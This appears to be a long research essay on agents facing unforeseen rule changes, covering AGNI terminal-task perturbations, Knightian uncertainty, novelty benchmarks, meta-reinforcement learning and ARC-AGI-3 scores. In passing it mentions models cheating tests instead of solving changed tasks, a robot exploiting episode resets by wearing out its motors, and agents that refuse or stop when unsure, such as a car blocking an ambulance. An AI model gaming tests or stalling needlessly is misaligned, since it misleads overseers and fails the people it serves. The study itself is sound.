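- what the agent expects to see
- which tools and commands it can use
- what it has permission or resources to do
- how commands and programs behave

For each group that suits the task, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes that would each break an assumption. It removes duplicates and impractical ideas, then writes the code for each remaining change and a solution adapted to it. AGNI keeps a change only if the adapted solution works and the original solution fails. GPT-5.5 must also solve the changed task at least once in eight fresh attempts, by dealing with the change rather than by cheating the test. The agent receives the original instructions and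 no warning of the change.

One task was to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING or INFO in some log files. AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, which put an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returned counts of zero. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files before counting. In another, the larger GPT-5.5 also identified the zeros as odd, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

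Singh and colleagues tested seven models on ET-eval, their set of 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 |
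| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 |

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success after a change. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and almost 13 points worse after them. Average success also fell on two other collections, by 26.0 points to 37.6% on TB-Lite and by 16.5 points to 39.8% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures do not measure how much an ordinary software update would lower success, because AGNI discards changes that leave the original solution working, and Singh and colleagues selected test pairs with drops ranging from mild to severe.

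Models that were told exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and its cause. Finding the cause was often harder than noticing that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised a problem in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to find the cause in 78.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%.

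### Training on the written changes

Singh and colleagues then used AGNI to train the model Qwen3-8B. They split 8,000 tasks from Endless Terminals in half and made a changed version of each task in the first half. One training set contained all 8,000 original tasks. An "unpaired" set combined the changed versions from the first half with the originals from the second. A "paired" set contained both versions of each task in the first half. All three sets were the same size, and they tested the trained models on other tasks.

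| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks in ET-eval | Changed tasks in ET-eval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Original and changed tasks, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Original and changed tasks, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Training on changed tasks more than doubled success on new changed tasks and barely reduced success on the originals. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% with paired training. Prompting and training the smaller model to label each command's purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised its score further, to 37.9%.

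Part of the gain may not require training on changed tasks. Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on original tasks with ECHO, a method that teaches the model to predict the terminal's output as well as complete the task. This version succeeded on 26.3% of changed tasks, almost as many as the model with unpaired practice. It was also much better at the original tasks, at 68.7%, so its success rate still fell sharply when the tasks changed.

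For premise 3, the origin of the test matters more than the size of the gain. AGNI wrote both the training changes and the test changes, using the same model, instructions and four groups of assumptions. The results therefore show that what a model learns from changes in some tasks carries over to similar changes in other tasks, but not whether it carries over to a new kind of change. The TB-Lite experiments don't settle this either. Success on changed tasks there rose from 2.7% after training on originals to 5.0% after paired training, but AGNI wrote those changes too, and only the underlying tasks came from elsewhere.

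The four groups would allow a more demanding test. One model could train on changes to what it sees, which tools it has and what it may do, and then be tested on the fourth group, changes in how commands behave. A second model could train on all four groups and a third on only the original tasks, which would give the three agents needed to calculate $T$. Singh and colleagues did not run this test or report results for each group separately.

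### A generator that can write any program

A generator that can write any program seems to have no missing axis. A program can delay a door's opening, reverse an agent's controls or charge a fee for each object touched. A language model that samples its words at random gives almost any program at least a tiny probability. If no axis is missing, nobody would need to choose the axes beforehand, and premise 3 would be false.

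AGNI partly supports this objection. One of its changes made Git, a program that tracks versions of files, silently reuse an earlier decision about two conflicting texts and mark the conflict as resolved. A designer listing parameters for a terminal would be unlikely to think of this. AGNI found it by examining what successful agents relied on in that task.

But a positive probability can be too small to matter, as with the waiting door that came up once per million episodes. A generator that chose every bit of a program by tossing a coin could produce every possible rule, but a rule that needed 40 particular bits would turn up about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. A language model is far better than a coin at writing working programs because it tends to write code that resembles what it has learned. It will therefore often produce familiar kinds of rule change and seldom strange ones.

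Qwen3-8B trained on only 4,000 changed tasks. If these were independent draws, a kind of change that AGNI generates once in 40,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance of being absent. Even if it did appear, it might be in only one of the 4,000 tasks.

The instructions to GPT-5.5 probably strengthen its habits. They describe ten patterns of change as examples, not as a checklist, but several of the changes that Singh and colleagues publish follow these patterns closely, including a repeated header row in a data file, a different text encoding and a command replaced by a faulty copy. The Git decision has no such obvious counterpart in the instructions, so the examples influence what GPT-5.5 writes without limiting it completely.

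Filters then remove some of what it writes. If GPT-5.5 can solve a changed task in only one attempt out of 20, the chance that it succeeds at least once in eight attempts is

$$1-0.95^8\approx0.34,$$

so AGNI would discard about two thirds of such tasks. The adapted solution has already shown that they are possible. This filter therefore removes difficult changes as well as impossible ones, and the difficult ones may be those for which an agent most needs practice. Other restrictions are deliberate. AGNI never changes the goal or the test of success, and it breaks one assumption at a time. It could not prepare an agent for a user who starts to want something different.

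Code also has to represent the world well enough to be useful. In a terminal, a program that makes a folder read-only produces the real condition, but a program that simulates mud is only as accurate as its model of mud. A generator for robots could therefore be able to write any program and still train its agents on mud that doesn't behave like real mud.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong, because nobody has to name each axis in advance. People still choose the model, its instructions and the filters, and those choices affect which changes occur often enough for an agent to learn from them. They can check for some of the resulting gaps. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort changes by mechanism when they selected their test pairs, with a category for any that did not fit. A similar count of the training changes would show which kinds were rare, but not which kinds GPT-5.5 never wrote.

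## Rule changes that nobody foresaw

According to Premise 4, agents in the open world will face rule changes on axes that nobody chose. This premise is hard to test because anyone who can describe such a change has already foreseen it. Lehman and colleagues give the fullest argument for it, starting from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

A roulette player faces only risk, because they know all the possible numbers and how likely each one is. As an extreme case of uncertainty, Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

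On their account, reinforcement learning deals only with risk. Its standard theory assumes a closed world, in which the environments an agent meets in use come from the same source as its training environments and never change. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in many ways, for example by letting transition probabilities vary within bounds, but someone still has to supply the bounds. The theory also limits how much the future matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so the agent is almost indifferent to distant disasters. And if every episode starts afresh, a robot can wear out its motors to finish slightly sooner, because it starts the next episode with new ones.

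### Can training for the foreseen make an agent worse?

Lehman and colleagues go further and claim that optimising for foreseen situations can make an agent more brittle in unforeseen ones, because the agent gains by treating the closed-world assumptions as true. They compare this with the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models in which risky loans would not default together. They support the claim with a diagram and this analogy, but no experiment.

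This could happen in the grid world. Suppose an untrained agent sometimes stands at the door for ten steps after putting in a key, which would open the waiting door. But waiting never helps in the 24 training rule sets. With a discount factor of 0.99, one pause of ten steps multiplies the return by $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$, and five pauses multiply it by about 0.61, so training removes the habit. For a policy that needs only one pause, the habit would raise the expected return if more than about 10% of doors required a wait, but a designer who has not thought of waiting doors cannot estimate that percentage.

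Evidence from tool-using language models fits half of this claim. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, narrow training on clean examples made the model more brittle after runtime errors, while training on variants made it less brittle, at least for errors that a second attempt could fix. Training on variants probably helps or hurts depending on whether the habits it rewards are useful after the change.

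### The unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues question the common hope that a neural network will generalise from what it knows to what it doesn't. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then meets an unforeseen species whose measurements fall among those of familiar mushrooms. A network trained in a closed world may classify the new species as edible, but they argue that an agent in an open world should probably leave it alone.

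Suppose a meal has a value of 1 and death has a value of -100. Eating a mushroom then has positive expected value only if the chance that it is deadly is below 1 in 101. An agent that has encountered a thousand similar mushrooms, all edible, might estimate a chance well below that, but those mushrooms belonged to known species. If a new species has even a 5% chance of being deadly, the expected value of eating it is $0.95-5=-4.05$.

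This is a good argument against treating resemblance as knowledge, but a weaker one against using probabilities, since the cautious agent has just used one. The agent needs some sign that the species is new, because caution about new species won't help if the mushroom looks exactly like a familiar one.

Refusing is also unusually safe here, because the agent can eat something else. But a driverless car that stops whenever it encounters something unfamiliar may block an ambulance. Lehman and colleagues accept that detecting novelty doesn't settle the harder question of how to respond, which depends heavily on the situation.

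### Many bets instead of one policy

"Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning" contrasts anticipate-and-train with a strategy it calls "diversify-and-filter". Its main example is biological evolution, which keeps producing organisms that survive in different ways, while later events eliminate those whose ways fail. Organisms also create new problems for one another, so the conditions for survival keep changing. Zebra mussels evolved in Europe, yet they spread rapidly in the North American Great Lakes after arriving in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s. Science and market competition work similarly, with rival theories and firms in place of organisms.

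The mussels are a selected example, because nobody notices the species that arrive in ballast tanks and die. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which lasted for more than 200 million years and then went extinct. Evolution's record shows that some lineages survive unforeseen changes, but not that a typical organism does.

Suppose each of 50 policies has an independent 5% chance of coping with an unforeseen rule change. The chance that at least one copes is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, but on average 47 or 48 of them fail. A software company might accept those failures in a simulator, but it could not release 50 driving policies on public roads and keep the ones that did not crash.

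The proposal for machine learning is therefore more modest. It is to train many different solutions to ordinary tasks, then discard those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. Those cases must still be imagined in advance. Lehman and colleagues concede that training on scenarios invented by a language model still relies on anticipate-and-train. They also know of no work that has used open-ended search to tackle Knightian uncertainty directly, so this alternative has no experimental results to compare with those of domain randomization.

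### Three objections

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event," he wrote. If he was right, every future rule change has a probability, and a designer who leaves one out of the generator has made a mistake. Lehman and colleagues reply by asking how a caveman, who had no concept of a computer, could have estimated the year people would invent the graphics processor.

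Bayesian updating cannot shift probability to a possibility that was left off the original list. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Bayesian framework that rates an experiment by how much uncertainty it removes. It gives the example of a baker who wants to know whether the family likes vanilla, almond, lemon or coffee flavouring best. Each tasting shifts probability among those four, but none can shift any to cardamom, because it is not on the list.

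The baker could add an entry for "something else", and statisticians can estimate its probability. By the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If an operator has logged 200 rule changes and 30 kinds have occurred only once, that chance is about 15%. This supports Friedman's point that an event can have a probability before anyone can describe it. But the estimate assumes that future changes come from the same source as past ones, which may not be true in an open world. A generator also can't build a practice environment from "something else", because it has no transition rule.

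Another objection is that no method could pass the test, since none can guarantee success after an arbitrary change. For example, suppose two unmarked levers appear beside the door in the grid world. One opens the door and the other ends the episode without reward, and each lever is equally likely to be the one that opens the door. Any policy that pulls a lever has a 50% chance of success on its first attempt, whether training or evolution produced it.

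Lehman and colleagues answer that some policies still cope with surprises better than others. In normal conditions, an aircraft does slightly better by carrying only enough fuel to reach its destination, but extra fuel gives the crew more options in many unexpected situations, without anyone having to list them. I find this convincing, but the argument works only because real surprises are not arbitrary. A headwind, a closed runway and a long queue to land all use up fuel.

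The last objection is that most real changes resemble earlier ones. If surprises have enough in common for a fuel reserve to help, they may have enough in common for practice on variants to help too. Lehman and colleagues partly agree. They write that very broad training data, combined with the ability of large networks to generalise, covers much of what language models encounter, and that many routine situations may not require any ability to handle Knightian uncertainty. The two sides still disagree about how often other situations occur and how much harm they do, and neither has offered measurements.

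### An agent whose list of states can grow

If a complete list is impossible, one response is to let the agent extend its own. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, give a formal model of this. The agent keeps a table that estimates, for every state it knows and every action, how much reward it can still collect in the episode. At first some states have no row in the table because the agent does not know that they exist. Learning then proceeds as follows:

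1. In a known state, the agent takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which includes a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.
2. In a state that is missing from the table, it takes the action with the highest average estimate across the known states.
3. After the episode, it adds the new state to the table and fills the row with averages from the known states.
4. It updates its estimates and returns to the same starting state for another episode.

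If three known states are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a newly discovered one starts at their average, 0.6, because there is no information about that state in particular.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's total regret over $T$ episodes is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT}+H^4SA+H^2S\sqrt{T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Regret here means the reward lost compared with an agent that knew every state and acted optimally from the start. No term grows faster than $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Starting out unaware of some states costs little in the long run.

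The model makes demanding assumptions. The states and actions are finite, the set of actions is fixed, and the true transition rules and rewards stay the same from one episode to the next. The agent only learns more about a fixed world, so the model does not cover a door that begins to require a wait on day 100.

Every state must also be reachable in one step from every other, whichever action the agent takes. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability over a million episodes of ten steps, the formula in the proof requires each of these transitions to have a probability of at least 0.04%. This limits the world to about 2,400 states, and the agent will probably have visited all of them within the first 1,000 episodes, so the guarantee does not cover an event that occurs once in a decade.

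Under a further assumption, the "homeland condition", unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state. The grid world violates this condition if the agent has not yet seen the second room, because the goal is there. Zhu and colleagues defend it as a description of exploration where high-value targets exist but the risk is high.

Their agent would also treat the strange mushroom very differently, because the bonus for untried actions encourages it to take a bite. If the mushroom is deadly, the next episode starts as usual. The guarantee covers total losses over many episodes, so it is of little use where the first mistake is final. The main paper gives proofs but no experiment.

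Zhu and colleagues call this the first mathematical model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, but earlier work had addressed related problems. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes an agent that learns about unforeseen factors from an expert's advice and reaches an optimal policy in a world of about a million states. The advice can reveal only factors the expert already knows about. The paper also discusses a 2016 model, tested on a robot problem with about 1,000 states, in which a special "explore" move randomly reveals actions the agent did not know it had.

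### Surprises written by experimenters

Researchers have also tried to test agents on changes that the agents' builders did not foresee. The US defence research agency DARPA funded much of this work through a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty). DARPA's announcement defined a situation as novel if it broke any assumption, stated or unstated, in the agent's model of the world, including other agents and their interactions. This definition covers both a reversed motor and a waiting door, so the teams had to agree on narrower categories.

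*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, one of the programme's test systems, which changes the rules of Monopoly. Kejriwal and Thomas had demonstrated it in 2020. One team writes the rule changes and other teams build the agents, which must react at once without going offline to retrain. Separating the teams is the best feature of the design, because builders cannot tune an agent to a change they have not seen.

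GNOME can produce hundreds of changes, and even small ones can alter the strategy of the game. In the American edition, a player must own both dark-blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, each property becomes its own colour group, and a player who owns either can build on it at once. Adding dice has a less obvious effect. Oriental Avenue and Connecticut Avenue are three squares apart, so with two dice a player on the first has a 1 in 18 chance of landing on the second next turn. With three dice the chance is 1 in 216, and with four it is zero, so the owner of the whole group collects less rent from players who land on two of its properties in a row.

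Two of the three teams evaluated with GNOME by then used probabilistic reasoning or planning instead of reinforcement learning. Kejriwal and Thomas say it is not settled whether reinforcement learning is the best way to react almost immediately to unanticipated changes.

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026), a later study from the same programme, used tournaments in two games to measure how rule changes affect strategies that cannot adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Under the original rules, each player receives 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 10 and the other receives nothing. Thirty strategies played one another for 100 rounds per pairing, first under these payoffs and then under 20 altered versions. In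 two-player poker, ten strategies played 1,000 hands per pairing under the normal rules and under each of five changes, such as swapping the players' hands before the showdown.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 30 | 10 |
| Rule changes | 20 | 5 |
| Least affected strategies | Tit-for-tat and its variants stayed consistent | The random player had the highest average score |
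| Most affected strategies | Always cooperate, always defect | Always call, always raise |
| Changes with little effect | Multiplying every payoff by 10 or 100 | Reordering hands or cards, removing low cards |
| Changes with a large effect | Several reversals of the payoff order | Swapping hands (average shift about 0.09) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies shifted significantly at the 99% level, and one more did at the 95% level. The scores are relative, which limits what these shifts show about fragility. In each pairing, the two players' scores add up to 1, so the average over all strategies is always 0.5. If a rule change made every strategy play equally badly, this measure would not detect it.

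The measure also affects which strategies look robust. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, so the two players end up with nearly equal totals under almost any payoffs, which probably explains its steady scores. The random poker player was already beating some of the more elaborate strategies before the rules changed, and one of them kept only 24% of the money against it, so its high score reflects weak opponents as well as robustness.

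The results show that a strategy's success can depend on particular rules, and that some rule changes matter far more than others. But none of these strategies had trained on rule variants, so the results don't show whether varied training would have helped. Kejriwal and colleagues also note that the changes were discrete and well defined, whereas real ones may be gradual, and that their method cannot predict the effect of a new change without running the tournament.

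Someone also had to invent each of these changes. Goel, Tatiya and colleagues wrote 12 for each of four crafting tasks in *NovelGridworlds*. One puts a fence around objects the agent needs. Another shuffles the effects of the agent's commands, so that "turn left" might move it forward. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) later built *NovelGym*, a more flexible system that can alter the layout, the objects, the crafting recipes, the actions, their effects and their costs, in any combination. They still chose this list of what can change, although they describe the space of possible novelties as unbounded.

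Such tests therefore include only rule changes that their writers can imagine. Suppose an agent copes with all 20 changes in a test. Even if these were drawn at random from all the changes the writers would think of, the agent's true failure rate on that larger collection could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is still useful, because other people can foresee changes that the agent's builders did not. Once the writers publish their changes, though, the next builder can train on them.

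### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

Deployed agents face changes that no test team wrote. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The company wrote a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked for confirmation before proceeding. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion.

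This can happen suddenly. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, every car gets a prompt reply. If 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute, even though nothing about the individual junction has changed. After 20 minutes the queue holds 600 requests, so the next car waits ten minutes.

Waymo had foreseen dark signals but not the scale of this outage. It reported that asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. In the terms used for rule sets, this was closer to range extrapolation than to a new axis, but the quantity that left its range was the number of cars asking for help at once. That number depends on the whole fleet, so a simulator that runs one car at a time cannot produce a backlog, however many dark signals it contains. Waymo said it would give its cars specific information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively,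 and would revise the confirmation procedure for a larger fleet.

Eleven months earlier, Lehman and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical failure, in which hundreds of self-driving cars meet the same rare weather and all fail on the same day. They used it to show that training a single policy in isolation overlooks risks that many copies share. Because they had foreseen this general kind of failure in print, the case is weaker evidence about changes that nobody could anticipate than about changes that the people preparing a system leave out.

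## Whether varied training teaches agents to work out new rules

Waymo can now add city-wide power cuts to its simulations, but the next surprise will probably be something else. Training under many different rules might still help if it taught the agent to work out new ones.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Meta-reinforcement learning is the most direct attempt to teach this skill. The agent gets several trials in a row under the same rule set, where a trial is one run from the starting state until time runs out. Training repeats this cycle:

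1. The generator draws a rule set $\xi$ and a number of trials $k$.
2. The agent plays the first trial. At every step, its network receives the current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed, and adds them to its memory.
3. The environment returns to its starting state, but the memory keeps its contents.
4. The agent plays the remaining trials, and by the last one it can draw on everything that happened in the first $k-1$.
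5. The program clears the memory, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights.

The adjustment aims to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi,k}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\Big],$$

where $R_i$ is the return in trial $i$. An early trial that earns nothing can therefore be worthwhile if it reveals something useful for the later ones. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and whatever the agent learns about a new rule set has to go through its memory.

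The grid world shows why this training favours experiments. Suppose the door needs a key of one of four equally likely colours, and each trial leaves time to carry only one key to it. Over four trials, an agent that always brings the yellow key succeeds four times if yellow is right and never otherwise, so it averages one success. An agent that tries each colour in turn and then sticks with the one that works succeeds four, three, two or one times, depending on the colour. It averages 2.5 successes, but it needs a memory that survives the reset between trials.

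Now let the trials be longer, and let an agent that has trained on all 24 rule sets meet the waiting door. Blue is the right colour, and one key and a ten-step wait are enough. As the agent tries keys and walks off to fetch more, fewer and fewer of the familiar rule sets fit what it has seen:

| What has happened at the door | Familiar rule sets that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 24 |
| A yellow key has no effect | 18 |
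| A blue key stays in the door, which remains shut | 4 |
| A second blue key goes in, and the door remains shut | 2 |
| A third blue key goes in, and the door remains shut | 0 |

Two agents that scored equally well in training can behave differently from here. In every trial, one keeps fetching keys until time runs out. The other tries actions that never helped in training, such as walking along the wall or standing still, and eventually the door opens. The cause is still unclear, because the agent had both put in three blue keys and stood still for a while. In the second trial it can repeat both. In the third it can bring a single key and stand still, and when the door opens again, it has found a rule that none of the 24 rule sets contains.

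Meta-reinforcement learning directly rewards the elimination shown in the table. It is less clear whether it also produces the behaviour agents need next if no familiar rule fits.

### DeepMind's adaptive agent

In 2023, DeepMind tried this kind of training on a very large scale in XLand 2.0, which generates rules by combining objects and conditions. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* calls the resulting agent AdA. AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six trials per task. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds.

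DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had not trained on, drawn from the same distribution as its training tasks. It measured each score relative to that of a copy of AdA trained further on the test tasks, to approximate unlimited practice. AdA scored higher with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as AdA ever had in training. On the first trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to use repeated trials did not reduce its zero-shot performance.

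A second test used 30 hand-designed single-player tasks that required different kinds of adaptation. In one, the player has to discover which objects combine usefully, and some combinations lead to a dead end. AdA tried various pairs and sometimes got stuck when it had one or two trials, but with eight it went almost straight to the right objects and scored close to the copy with extra training. Across the 30 tasks, AdA's median score rose with practice about as steeply as human players' did, although the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

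Whether agents adapted in these tasks depended on the kind of memory they had. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, failed to adapt, while networks with attention, which can retrieve individual stored moments, succeeded. Drawing practice tasks evenly from the pool also gave much worse results than selecting tasks near the limit of the agent's ability.

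DeepMind also compared the pool of 25 billion tasks with one of 200 million. Networks of the same size scored higher on the test set after training on the larger pool, especially on tasks where they did badly, and the larger of two networks gained more. This supports the idea that variety teaches adaptation, but the totals overstate how much the variety of rules increased, because each task pairs a world (the terrain and objects) with a game (the goal and production rules).

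| | Small pool | Large pool | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 times |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 times |
| Tasks | 200 million | 25 billion | 125 times |

The larger pool therefore had ten times as many games. Because it also had more worlds, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the rules.

All 1,000 test tasks were fresh samples from the generator, so the results show that AdA could adapt within the support of the training distribution, as expected from the sampling argument. The hand-written tasks were further from that distribution. In one of them, Spacer Tool, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. People solved it, but AdA did not. DeepMind notes that such a situation is extremely rare in XLand.

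XLand's physics always allowed one object to push another, so this failure did not involve a new axis. But the training tasks hardly ever made such pushing worthwhile, much like the waiting door that comes up once in a million episodes. The human players had used objects to push other objects all their lives, so their success does not show that they learned to do it in a few trials.

Training also limited how long AdA could keep learning. After practice with at most six trials per task, it stopped improving at around 13 trials. When DeepMind raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the agent's memory to match, AdA kept improving over sessions of more than half an hour. The number of trials was thus another dimension on which the learning procedure AdA had acquired worked somewhat beyond its training range, but not indefinitely.

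Since 2023, researchers have recreated this kind of training in environments that need less compute, such as XLand-MiniGrid. Language models are now the best agents at discovering the rules of unfamiliar games, but their training is much harder to inspect.

### Recognition or learning

Lehman and colleagues argue that meta-reinforcement learning rewards something less than the ability to learn. They sketch how an optimal agent would behave after such training when it meets a task it cannot yet identify. It takes the actions that best distinguish between the possible tasks, then carries out a solution it learned in training. They call the sketch a caricature and accept that a real agent would mix these two steps. Still, the agent they describe can succeed by recognising which familiar task it faces, without learning a new skill.

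Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. If $h$ is the history of what the agent has done and seen, the probability of each rule set is

$$p(\xi\mid h)=\frac{p(\xi)\,P(h\mid\xi)}{\sum_{\xi'}p(\xi')\,P(h\mid\xi')}.$$

Here $P(h\mid\xi)$ is the probability that rule set $\xi$ would produce those observations, given the agent's actions. At the waiting door, this probability is zero for all 24 rule sets after the third blue key. The formula then becomes 0/0 and cannot guide the agent. The training objective cannot guide it either, because that history cannot occur in training.

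So the objection is right about what the training rewards, but it is less conclusive about what a trained network will do, because the sketch describes an optimal agent. A network of limited size may learn a general procedure more easily than a catalogue of half a million games.

A small prediction problem separates the two. Each task has a hidden slope $w$, and the learner sees points with $y=wx$ plus some noise. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 3, and the test slope is 1.8. A learner that recognises tasks asks which of the two familiar slopes fits better. With noise of variance 1 and 20 points at $x=1$ or $x=-1$, the expected logarithm of the odds in favour of slope 1 is

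$$20\times\frac{(3-1.8)^2-(1-1.8)^2}{2}=8,$$

which corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1. At $x=10$, this learner predicts 10 when the true value is 18, and more data only makes it more confident. A learner that fits a line to the points gets close to 18, although it never met the slope 1.8 in training.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Each task had several inputs, each with its own hidden slope. With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the recogniser and failed on new slopes. Beyond a threshold number of tasks, they behaved almost like ridge regression, a standard method for fitting lines, and handled unseen slopes. The predictor that would have been optimal for their training set behaves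 differently, so this is direct evidence against inferring what a trained network does from what an optimal agent would do.

The result is limited to straight lines with new slopes drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. Learning to fit any line does not teach a network to fit a curve. For example, fitting a straight line through the origin to points on the curve $y=x^2$, spread evenly on both sides of zero, gives a slope of 0 and so a prediction of 0 everywhere.

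Later studies tested transformers on tasks outside the training distribution, with mixed results. In *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear tasks from only part of the space of possible slopes. Once the training tasks were diverse enough, the networks could solve tasks from the whole space, a form of range extrapolation. But in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) found that transformers chose well among the families of functions in their training data and did badly on functions outside them. Varied training within a family can teach a network the whole family, but does not by itself teach it other families.

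These were prediction tasks without any actions. AnyMDP, which Wang, Shao and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates decision processes for agents by randomly filling in tables that give, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next states and the reward. Agents that trained on enough of these processes adapted to tasks outside the training set. The researchers report that wider generalisation tended to require more diverse training tasks and a longer period of adaptation.

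A table can express many rules that a designer never considered. It could represent the waiting door with ten extra states that count the steps, or swapped controls by exchanging two columns. But an agent can learn quickly only if it assumes that most rules are impossible. If it knows it is in one of 24 rule sets, it needs to press only a few keys to find out which. If it assumes only that each action always has the same effect in a given state, then in a world with 100 states and 5 actions it has to try all 500 combinations of state and action at least once to know all the rules.

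Training can teach agents to do more than recognize rules they have seen before. But discovering a new rule quickly depends on expectations about what rules are usually like, and agents form those expectations from earlier experience. They can therefore find an unfamiliar rule quickly when it resembles the kinds of rules they have already encountered.

### Games without instructions

Language models are trained on text about many kinds of rules, so they may have better expectations about new rules than an agent trained in one simulator. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether language models can use those expectations. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, whereas AdA always received a description of its goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according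 to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level, it is

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right\},$$

and later levels count for more. A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The scoring therefore penalises blind search heavily, and a low score does not always mean that the model failed to finish.

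At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Scores then rose very fast.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March release, revised figure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

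ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July record for Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores. A harness is the program that connects a model to a game. It shows the model each new screen, sends the model's chosen action to the game and determines how much of the past the model can still see. The model's weights do not change during play, so it can learn a game only from the information the harness keeps available to it.

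The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and carry them forward, but the model has to choose what to record. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, a step called compaction.

Astra's score depended more on what it could remember than on how long it could think. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. It also notes that press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

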